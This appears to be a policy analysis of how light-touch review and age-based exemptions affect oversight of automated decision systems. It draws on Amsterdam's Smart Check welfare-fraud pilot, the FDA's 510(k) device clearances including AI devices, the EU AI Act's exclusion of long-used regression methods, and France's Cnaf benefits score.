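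Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. As at Toeslagen, the model could therefore pick up any bias in how those cases were chosen.

The city defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups. In the first test, in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

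To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose investigators found serious errors in 40 of 100 applications from people with non-Western nationalities and in 20 of 100 from people with Western ones. If each error in the non-Western group counts as half a case, the group's error rate becomes 20 out of 80, or 25%. Counting each error in the Western group as one and a third cases raises its rate to 25% as well. The model is then less likely to score applications highly for characteristics that are merely more common among non-Western applicants.

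Reweighting seemed to work. The new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and leave out age. In March 2022 it still called for the experiment to end, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

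### The pilot

In spring 2023 the city began a pilot in which Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 live applications while a caseworker reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, though the city had designed it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of its original bias. Lighthouse also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

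The investigation does not establish why the bias reversed. One plausible reason is that the developers had chosen the weights to balance a set of past investigations, and new applicants are a different mix of people. Chance may also have contributed, since at the council's 3% rate the pilot would have included only about 48 fraudulent applications, though more would have contained serious mistakes.

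Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. He later said that he would have found such a biased pilot hard to justify. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

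### How far the comparison goes

DUO and Amsterdam used their scores for much the same purpose, so comparing them is a fair test of the idea that a simple technique needs less review. Officials could recite the criteria in DUO's one-line formula, but they could not tell from those criteria whom it would select. Amsterdam's Smart Check was harder to understand, yet the city learned more about its effects in a pilot of a few months than DUO learned about its own formula in 11 years. Smart Check was not inherently fairer, since its first version had a disparity about as large as that of DUO's formula, although the two figures measure different things.

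The period and the agency may explain the difference in scrutiny better than the technique does, so the two cases can't show that DUO neglected its profile because it was simple. Amsterdam designed Smart Check after the childcare scandal had begun to come out, and Trouw describes it as a deliberate attempt to avoid such disasters. The childcare model was a trained regression from the same years as DUO's formula, and Toeslagen did little to test it for bias either. It took journalists to expose the bias in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model in 2023.

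Unfair selection also continued in Amsterdam after the city stopped Smart Check. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

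### Should agencies profile applicants at all?

Some critics think better testing would not solve the problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, argued that reweighting might balance errors between migrants and non-migrants while leaving migrant women worse off, and that fixing this could still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. He also rejected predicting what an applicant will do from other people's past behaviour. He suggested the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) classifies DUO's profiling as discrimination by both race and socio-economic status. Amnesty and de Zwart both oppose any use of AI by public agencies for such decisions. Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, without using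 protected characteristics such as gender.

De Zwart is right about subgroups, since no agency can test every combination of characteristics. But the same limit applies to caseworkers, who are harder to test.

Random checks avoid the problem by giving everyone the same chance of a visit. But at the rates DUO found in 2014, catching 100 students who misused the grant would take about 2,800 random visits, compared with about 260 under the old process. Inspectors would visit around 2,700 innocent students instead of 160. If the aim is mainly to deter cheating, an agency could make far fewer random visits and accept that it will miss most of the cheats.

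## Medical devices cleared because they resemble older ones

Most medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reach the market because they resemble an older device. People study Robodebt and the A-level algorithm because they went wrong, so those cases can't show how often lighter review ends badly. Device clearances are better evidence because the FDA has cleared tens of thousands of devices this way and publishes which ones manufacturers later recalled.

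### The 510(k) route

The route takes its name from section 510(k) of the US law on food, drugs and cosmetics. A manufacturer has to do the following:

1. Choose a predicate, an older device whose clearance supports the clearance of the new one. The predicate must have been legally on sale, usually because the FDA had cleared it or because it was on the market before 1976, when Congress gave the agency broad powers to review devices.
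2. Show that both devices have the same intended use.
3. Show that they use the same technology, or that the differences raise no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness.
4. If the technology differs, supply evidence that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

The maker of a digital thermometer could choose an earlier digital thermometer, point out that both measure body temperature, and test the two in the same water bath. The maker usually wouldn't need a clinical trial. The FDA's draft *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* lists four situations in which data from patients may be necessary: the new device is for different patients or conditions, its technology differs, laboratory tests can't show whether the two devices are equivalent, or a new or greater risk has been found in the earlier device.

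About 98% of the devices that need review before sale take this route, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a legal defence of it. Nearly all the rest go through premarket approval, where the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials.

### How small differences add up

An artificial hip has a ball, fixed to the thighbone, that turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. Surgeons have used metal balls in metal cups since the 1930s, according to *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*. In the late 1950s John Charnley developed a hip with a plastic cup. It needed fewer early repeat operations and largely replaced the metal-on-metal hips. *Metal-on-Metal Hip Retrieval Analysis* reports that components had come loose in 67% of the early metal-on-metal hips.

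The plastic cups in hip implants wore out after 10 to 15 years, a serious problem for younger patients. In the 1990s manufacturers returned to metal cups, with better alloys and more precise machining. One design put a metal lining inside an otherwise standard plastic cup. Each change had some kind of precedent, but the good record belonged mostly to hips with plastic cups, and metal cups had a long record of poor results.

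The new hips may have exposed thousands of patients to high levels of chromium and cobalt, according to *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants*. The metals damaged muscle and bone and left some people with long-term disabilities. Australian health authorities identified the problem only after the hips were in use. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists these hips among the results of predicate creep. This happens when the FDA clears a series of devices that each differ slightly from the last, for example in material, power source or the part of the body they are for.

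A short clinical trial might have missed the harm too. The patient in the retrieval report had few symptoms ten years after the operation, despite a dramatic reaction in the tissue around the joint.

Predicate creep is hard to notice because the change from one version to the next can be small. Suppose an implant fails in 2% of patients, and each new version fails 10% more often than the one before. The second version fails in 2.2% of patients. A trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. After ten such steps, the failure rate is 2% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2%. A trial comparing the latest version with the original would need only about 530 patients in each group, but the 510(k) route requires a comparison only with the chosen predicate.

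Sometimes nobody outside the company can check the original's record either. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the public files on 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. The FDA's website had no safety information about the two that were on sale before 1976, one of which, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. The summaries for six others were missing. The remaining three summaries mentioned laboratory tests without giving the results and presented no clinical data. The manufacturers may have had good evidence that they never published.

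The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review this clearance route, and in 2011 the institute concluded that clearance generally doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective. The FDA had never systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices at the start of the chains of predicates, so a new device could match a predicate that was itself unsafe or ineffective. The institute's committee recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it.

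### Do recalled predicates lead to recalled devices?

Two studies published together in *JAMA* in January 2023 tested whether a device's predicates help predict its recall. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, and Class I, the most serious, means the fault is likely to injure or kill people. Many recalls require only a repair or new instructions.

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 4,007 (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. The risk of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 15.8 points.

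Only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, cited such predicates. Even if those predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices, so banning them would hardly change the total.

Devices that cited more predicates also had more recalls. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) suggests this may be because unusual combinations of older devices create new problems. The age of the predicates is more relevant to familiarity. Devices whose newest predicate was fairly old had slightly fewer recalls (by 0.8 points for each standard deviation of age). The faults of an older predicate have had more time to emerge, so this may be evidence for trusting a long record. Or the reason may be that products in slow-changing fields are simpler and safer.

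*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) started from 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates were identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Because the sample contained only recalled devices, this figure does not measure how often devices with such predicates go on to have a Class I recall. In a comparison with matched controls, which is better evidence, devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

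Neither study proves that a bad predicate causes a bad device. The predicate for an infusion pump is normally another infusion pump, and if pumps are risky, both will tend to have recalls however the FDA reviews them. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. An expert quoted by RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, objected that a recall can result from unforeseen events or a later change to the product, and that nobody can know whether a predicate will be recalled in future. That is a reasonable defence of the reviewers, but Everhart and colleagues counted ongoing recalls, which a reviewer could have looked up.

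The results partly support the reasoning behind the 510(k) route, since they suggest that similar devices tend to have similar records. If so, a predicate's failures should count against a new device as much as its successes count for it. But Kadakia and colleagues point out that the regulations allow a manufacturer to rely on a predicate with a Class I recall.

### The case for keeping the route

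Nearly nine in ten devices in Everhart's sample had no Class I or Class II recall, and Class I recalls, the most serious kind, are especially rare. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared over 16 years.

*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%) were of devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Critics sometimes point to the large share of recalls that involve these devices, but 71% is low if the route handles about 98% of reviewed devices.

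*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared the two routes using 28,556 devices. Devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and had high-risk recalls at 7.3 times the rate. The FDA requires premarket approval for the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, so the difference presumably reflects mostly what the devices are for. The recalls still show that clinical trials miss many faults.

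Small changes can also cause problems in devices that have passed full review. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall, although heavy use of a device could lead to more modifications and more recalls. Recalls probably understate how often devices harm patients, according to the study.

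The FDA's critics have a stronger case about which devices received the lighter review. Of the 80 devices in the 2005–2009 count, 13 belonged to the high-risk category that is supposed to get premarket approval. Between 2003 and 2007, the agency cleared 228 submissions for devices in that category through the 510(k) route. It was a mistake to give these devices a lighter review, however closely they resembled older ones, because a failure could be very serious.

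Pinar Karaca-Mandic, one of Everhart's co-authors, says that the route "energizes innovation and competition" and wants the FDA to supplement it with more guidance. Requiring a trial for every device would delay useful improvements, and doctors would learn very little from a trial of something like a thermometer.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring them. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software for heart scans, reports that 97.1% of devices took this route and 3.2% were backed by high-quality clinical trials, though these figures may cover only heart devices.

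Many AI devices were cleared by comparison with an older device, called a predicate, that contained no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) found that more than a third of those cleared between 2019 and 2021 had a direct predicate without AI. The share was similar in 2024, when 50 of the 141 main predicates for AI devices had no AI, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

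A change of technique isn't necessarily a problem. If a neural network replaces a hand-written program for measuring the heart, the manufacturer can run both on the same scans and see which measures better. But the old program's years of reliable service are little evidence of how the network will perform on scans from a hospital unlike the ones that supplied its training scans.

A change of task is harder to justify. Muehlematter and colleagues found that tasks changed frequently along the chains of predicates, especially in radiology, and considered this a safety concern, though only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself. Some predicates were also new. In 2024, 14 predicates each supported more than one AI device, and they were reused a median of 1.4 years after their own clearance.

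#### Recalls and clinical evidence

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no test on past patients' data or in a prospective trial.

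In that study, 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Part of this is inevitable, because a device cleared last year can only have had an early recall. But the study's survival curve, which allows for the shorter follow-up, still shows 3.4% of devices recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt how much the missing validation mattered. Of the 903 devices it covers, 43 (4.8%) had a recall. The rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, however, the estimated first-year recall risk for a typical device with no reported problems was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty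 ranges overlapped almost completely.

Hardware was a much stronger predictor. Among devices that combined software with a machine, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so it could explain some of their result. It also suggests that many recalls of "AI devices" had more to do with the machine than with the AI. The two studies used overlapping lists of devices, so they don't independently confirm each other.

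A reported clinical study may not be a good one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported clinical studies, but only 4 of the 13 had details of the study's design.

A smaller share of AI devices has been recalled than the 11.4% in Everhart's sample, but many are new. Recalls may also be a poor way to catch the faults most typical of AI. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in a model's accuracy as patients or scanners change is not a reportable event, so it won't appear in the FDA's database of adverse events.

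#### A request to skip clearance

In October 2025 the radiology software company Harrison.ai, through a consultancy, asked the FDA to exempt some devices from 510(k) review. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), a manufacturer with one cleared device for detecting, diagnosing or triaging disease on scans could have launched similar ones without a 510(k) submission if it agreed to monitor them after sale. The FDA would have relied on its familiarity with the manufacturer instead of reviewing each new product.

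The company made a serious argument about delay in *Closing the AI innovation gap*, which cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. The company blames regulation for this low use, although the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025.

The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of them opposed to it. The most persuasive evidence in its reply, which Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, concerned one type of software. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every submission of this type that it eventually cleared, each time partly because of weak performance tests or results. In many of these cases, the manufacturer already had a similar product on the market. The holds show that experienced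 manufacturers regularly sent in inadequate evidence, but they don't prove that the products would have harmed anyone.

The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily spot the software's mistakes. If a program flags a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy. Monitoring after sale could easily miss such errors.

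### When a cleared device changes

Under FDA rules, a manufacturer must by default submit a new 510(k) if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. AI software is awkward to regulate this way because developers can retrain it often. Manufacturers have generally kept the cleared version fixed.

A 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which FDA slides describe as open to all kinds of devices. The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another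 submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some modifications still require one.

Suppose a company sells software that finds lumps on lung scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from a new scanner if the new version finds at least as many lumps on a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. Software that also judged whether a lump was cancerous would fall outside the plan. This is a much stronger basis for lighter review than resemblance alone, because the FDA has agreed in advance what the company will test. But if the plan let each version be slightly worse than the last, the losses could add up, as they do in a chain of predicates. Holding every version to the same fixed standard would prevent this.

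Generative AI, which produces text or images, may not fit the route as well. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper proposes no policy change but acknowledges that these devices may bring risks that earlier AI devices did not. One option it discusses is testing a device's competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no device on the market was yet using generative AI in a regulated way. The first ones will therefore have no close predicate.

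## The EU AI Act's exclusion of long-used statistical methods

The FDA gives a lighter review to a medical device that resembles an older one, but the European Union's AI Act may require no review at all for a system that uses an older method. The Act's duties apply only to systems it defines as AI, and the European Commission's guidelines on that definition treat many years of use as a possible sign that a system falls outside it.

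The Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets its most detailed rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, assessing students or choosing job applicants. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, train it on good and unbiased data, document it, provide for human oversight and monitor it in use. These duties would have required Toeslagen to look for bias in the claims it used to train its model before it scored anyone.

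The Act's high-risk list classifies systems mostly by what they are used to decide, but it covers only systems that meet the Act's definition of AI. A calculation outside that definition can't be classed as high-risk, even if its result determines whether a family can pay its rent.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Nearly all software runs on a machine and produces outputs, and adapting is optional, so most of the argument is about what counts as inference. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, says that inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". It also says the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

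### What the guidelines leave out

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. In paragraphs 40 to 51, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe four kinds of system that fall outside it:

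1. Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, which is the search for the best value of something. One example is a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can share out its bandwidth faster.
2. Basic data processing, in which the computer follows fixed rules and learns nothing. Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards belong here.
3. Classical heuristics, or programmed rules of thumb, such as a chess program that judges positions without having learned from past games.
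4. Simple prediction, where a basic statistical rule could perform as well as the system does. The guidelines mention forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Most of these examples are harmless. But the Commission describes the exclusions by technique, and nothing in these paragraphs limits them to harmless uses.

Paragraph 42 is the most relevant to old statistical methods. It excludes systems that improve optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that such systems can infer, but considers them basic data processing. It adds that one indication of this could be that a system has been "used in consolidated manner for many years".

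### Is all regression excluded?

A computer uses an optimisation method to find the regression weights that best fit the past cases, but regression is not really an optimisation method itself. On a narrow reading, paragraph 42 excludes only tools that make such calculations faster, so a finished regression that produces risk scores would still count as AI. On a broad reading, the Commission meant to exclude regression itself.

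In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (September 2026), Villalobos-Quesada considers the narrow reading more likely. The rest of the guidelines mostly support it. The examples after paragraph 42 are about speeding up weather simulations and managing satellite traffic, and paragraph 45 contrasts improving a system's computing performance with adjusting how it makes decisions. Paragraph 34 also lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI, without requiring the training to use anything more advanced than regression.

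Others read the exclusion broadly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, published the day the guidelines came out, that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector, especially banks, had requested. The legal blog Data Protection Report expected the industry to welcome this, because lenders and insurers commonly use regression to score customers, and many of those systems would otherwise face the high-risk duties. If Bertuzzi is right, the wording may reflect lobbying more than any belief that old methods are safe.

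Villalobos-Quesada also applied the definition to SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates a person's chance of having certain rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the questions, and a computer calculated the weights from earlier patients' answers. The weights are now fixed, and a patient could in principle calculate the score by hand.

SPIDeRR clearly meets four of the definition's seven elements. It doesn't adapt after deployment, but the definition doesn't require adaptation. The remaining two elements, autonomy and inference, are harder to judge. The system inferred its weights during training, but in use it only adds up numbers. The Commission says an element need not be present in both phases, which suggests inference during training is enough. But neither the guidelines nor the Act specifies how much inference or autonomy a system needs, and Villalobos-Quesada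 could not reach a firm answer. A hospital or benefits office with a similar scorecard would have the same problem.

### Should years of use count?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, objected as soon as the guidelines appeared. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the Act covers logistic regression when it helps make decisions about people, such as whether they are eligible for benefits. ICCL also accuses the Commission of contradicting recital 12, under which any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing. A regression trained on past cases learns from data. ICCL calls the reasoning based on years of use "bizarre" and says the length of use should be irrelevant. The Commission kept the sentence about long use when it adopted the guidelines in July.

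ICCL is right about this. A regression does the same calculation whether people have used it for a week or for fifty years, so you can't tell from its age whether it infers. The Commission also applies its exclusion of long-used methods inconsistently. It gives trained spam filters and early medical expert systems as examples of AI, although both have been around for decades.

Years of use could still be a rough guide to a system's safety, if not to whether it counts as AI, but paragraph 42 does not require evidence of how well the system worked in those years, whether anyone would have noticed its mistakes, or whether its use has changed. For more than 30 years before Robodebt, Australian agencies sometimes averaged welfare recipients' incomes, and DUO scored students with the same formula for 11 years before anyone measured which students it selected.

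#### The case for a narrower law

The main defence of the exclusions is proportionality. High-risk duties take time and money, and a hospital should probably not need the same paperwork for a short scorecard as for a neural network that nobody can interpret. Villalobos-Quesada reports that uncertainty already leads people to read the definition too cautiously, and warns that this burdens simple statistical systems unnecessarily. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more generally that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Data Protection Report suggests another rationale, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand.

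The Act already spares harmless systems. The European Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems have no duties under it, because their uses are neither banned, nor high-risk, nor subject to its transparency rules. An online shop that uses regression to choose which shoes to show its customers would face few, if any, duties even if its system counted as AI. Excluding regression therefore makes a difference mainly where the use is risky, as with credit scores or benefit checks. If the duties are too heavy for simple methods in those uses, lawmakers could lighten them without removing them.

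The phrase "many years" does not provide the legal certainty that could otherwise justify the exclusion. Recital 12 calls for a clear definition, but it is unclear how many years are enough, or whether a new system qualifies when only its technique has been used that long. Stating that all regression is covered, or that none is, would provide that certainty.

The strongest defence of the exclusion is probably that data protection and discrimination law still apply to systems outside the AI Act. The Dutch data protection authority found both Toeslagen's use of nationality and DUO's algorithm unlawful without relying on the Act. But it did so only after the agencies had stopped using them, whereas the Act's high-risk duties are meant to make developers look for such problems beforehand.

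### Delays, and relief for systems already in use

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

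The amendments did not change the definition of AI. In 2026 the Commission also issued draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. These guidelines do not help determine whether a regression is AI.

One amendment adds a drawback to the exclusion. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The lawmakers' example is a risk-scoring tool that could unfairly keep people from public services. This permission doesn't cover systems that aren't AI, although those may need such tests just as much. DUO, for example, held no data on its students' migration background.

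A separate rule applies whatever technique a system uses. A high-risk system already in use before the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* sets out the old and new versions of the rule side by side.

A bank that introduces an AI credit score in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties as long as the design stays much the same. The developer can also sell further copies of the same model to other banks, because the European Union counts from the date the first copy went into service.

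This relief is easier to justify than paragraph 42, because redesigning a working system to meet new rules can be expensive and companies need time. But a system's risk can change even if its design doesn't. DUO's formula stayed the same while the population it scored shifted to mostly vocational students, and a rule based only on design would not have counted that change. The relief also gives a private company a reason to keep an old model that it should replace.

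### Risky systems that aren't AI

In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (2025), Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues tried to find out how many risky systems a law limited to AI would miss in the Australian state of New South Wales. They started from a list, compiled with the state's ombudsman, of 163 automated decision systems that state departments and agencies were using or developing in early 2024. The list leaves out the police, whom the ombudsman does not oversee.

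One researcher used a short description of each system to judge whether it was AI and to rate its risk under both the EU Act and the state's own AI framework. The researcher judged whether a system was AI using the EU definition and the Commission's guidelines. The state's framework lists six warning signs, such as influencing an official decision or handling sensitive data, and any one of them makes a system "potentially elevated risk". The researcher could make both the AI judgment and the state risk rating for 113 of the systems.

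| | Not AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not potentially elevated risk | 34 | 30 |
| Potentially elevated risk | 29 | 20 |

Of the 49 systems with potentially elevated risk, 29 (59%) were not AI. The state's framework applies only to AI, so it would not require an assessment of those 29.

The table also shows that, on these ratings, the AI label was no better than random selection at identifying riskier systems. Of the 50 AI systems, 20 (40%) were of potentially elevated risk, compared with 29 (46%) of the 63 others. If the government reviewed only the AI systems, it would find 20 of the riskier ones, while reviewing 50 of the 113 systems at random would find about 22 on average. The difference is far too small to mean that AI is safer.

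The ratings are rough, however. A second researcher rated the risk of 34 systems as yes, no or could not tell, and agreed with the first on only 18. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, one of the two could not tell. In the other four, three of which involved chatbots, they gave opposite answers. Nobody double-checked which systems were AI. Random mistakes in rating risk or identifying AI would push the 40% and the 46% closer together, so the true link between AI and risk, whether positive or negative, may be stronger than the table suggests.

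The threshold for "potentially elevated risk" is also low. The main rater put a system that refunds road tolls in that category, and the study did not look for actual harm. Agencies may have developed the 29 systems with great care. The state's framework also tells officials to include a system when in doubt, so they may assess some of the 29 anyway.

The study is better evidence about fixed rules than about regression. More than 20 of the listed systems were described in terms such as "rule-based" or "automated decision trees". They include one that helps set the security classification of prison inmates and one that manages defendants entering a drug court programme. A mistake in either could matter a great deal, although people make the final decision in most of the systems surveyed.

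Bello y Villarino and colleagues conclude that such frameworks should cover all automated decision systems in the public sector, as Canada's federal directive does. They also point out that a law limited to AI gives officials reasons to avoid calling a system AI, or to keep an outdated system when a better replacement would count as AI.

### Would the Act have covered the three scandals?

None of the three systems was ever subject to the Act. Each had a use that probably belongs on the Act's high-risk list, but that does not determine whether the systems were AI.

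Robodebt was not AI on any reading of the guidelines, although it affected hundreds of thousands of people. The software learned nothing and applied a rule that people wrote, dividing someone's reported income by the number of fortnights.

Ofqual's A-level model was probably not AI either. Officials specified each step, and the calculation relied mainly on a school's past results and a national table of how earlier pupils had done. That resembles the simple prediction in paragraphs 49 to 51. The classification is in some doubt because the table came from data, and under recital 12, deriving a model from data counts as inference. The test in paragraph 49 is whether a basic statistical rule could perform as well. In Ofqual's trials, the simple model matched or beat several elaborate regressions, so someone could argue that even those regressions weren't AI.

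The Dutch childcare model is the hardest to classify. Toeslagen trained it on claims labelled right or wrong, much like the fraud detection that paragraph 34 calls AI, and retrained it from time to time. But it was a logistic regression, so under the broad reading of paragraph 42 it was outside the Act. Under the narrow reading, which seems better, it was AI. Bello y Villarino and colleagues illustrate the confusion. They think the Commission wants to cover methods that go beyond traditional ones "like regression", yet they describe the algorithms in the Dutch scandal as advanced, with learning capabilities.

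Of the two later Dutch fraud checks, the Act would probably have covered Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city tested for bias, but not DUO's formula, which nobody tested for years. Smart Check was AI because it learned its curves from past investigations. DUO's formula probably wasn't, because it was a hand-built rule, though officials had used some data to set its weights.

Being covered by the Act might not have prevented the scandals. Ofqual tested its model extensively and still had to meet the minister's target for grades. The officials behind Robodebt disregarded legal advice that the scheme was unlawful, and might have disregarded another legal duty too.

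### A French benefits score built on regression

Cnaf, France's national family benefits agency, uses a logistic regression to help choose whose benefits to check. The latest version, DMDE 2026, has been in use since January 2026, according to the agency's April press kit (Cnaf, 2026). Local offices also select files when their computers, staff or partner organisations detect an inconsistency, according to the agency's detailed description of the model (Cnaf, 2026).

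Cnaf uses the model to find files likely to contain an overpayment of at least €600 lasting six months or more. In June 2025 the model had 17 variables, according to minutes of the agency's ethics committee (Cnaf, 2025), which describe the regression as relatively simple and entirely explainable. Cnaf trained the model on two samples of checks, from 2022 and 2023, that were representative of all benefit recipients. This avoids Toeslagen's mistake of training a model largely on claims it had itself selected. Even with representative data, a score can still concentrate checks on particular groups if overpayments really are more common among them.

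The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and other organisations are challenging the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that Cnaf recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study. In its court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) specifies that the study covered both the new model and its 2018 predecessor, which Cnaf used until January 2026. Cnaf published the new model's source code that month, after earlier refusing to release the code of the algorithm in use. In *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the lawyers' union Syndicat des avocats de France said it expected a public hearing in the spring. The claimants want the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

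They can't rely on the AI Act's high-risk duties, which don't apply yet, so the case tests how much other law can do. In November 2025, an ethics working group advising Cnaf warned, in minutes published by Cnaf (2025), that the score could legally count as an automated decision even when a person is involved, if it largely determines the outcome.

The AI Act may later apply to the French score. If a regression trained on past files counts as AI, Cnaf will have to meet the high-risk duties by August 2030, or from December 2027 if it significantly changes the design after that date. These duties will never apply to the score if the broad reading of paragraph 42 prevails.

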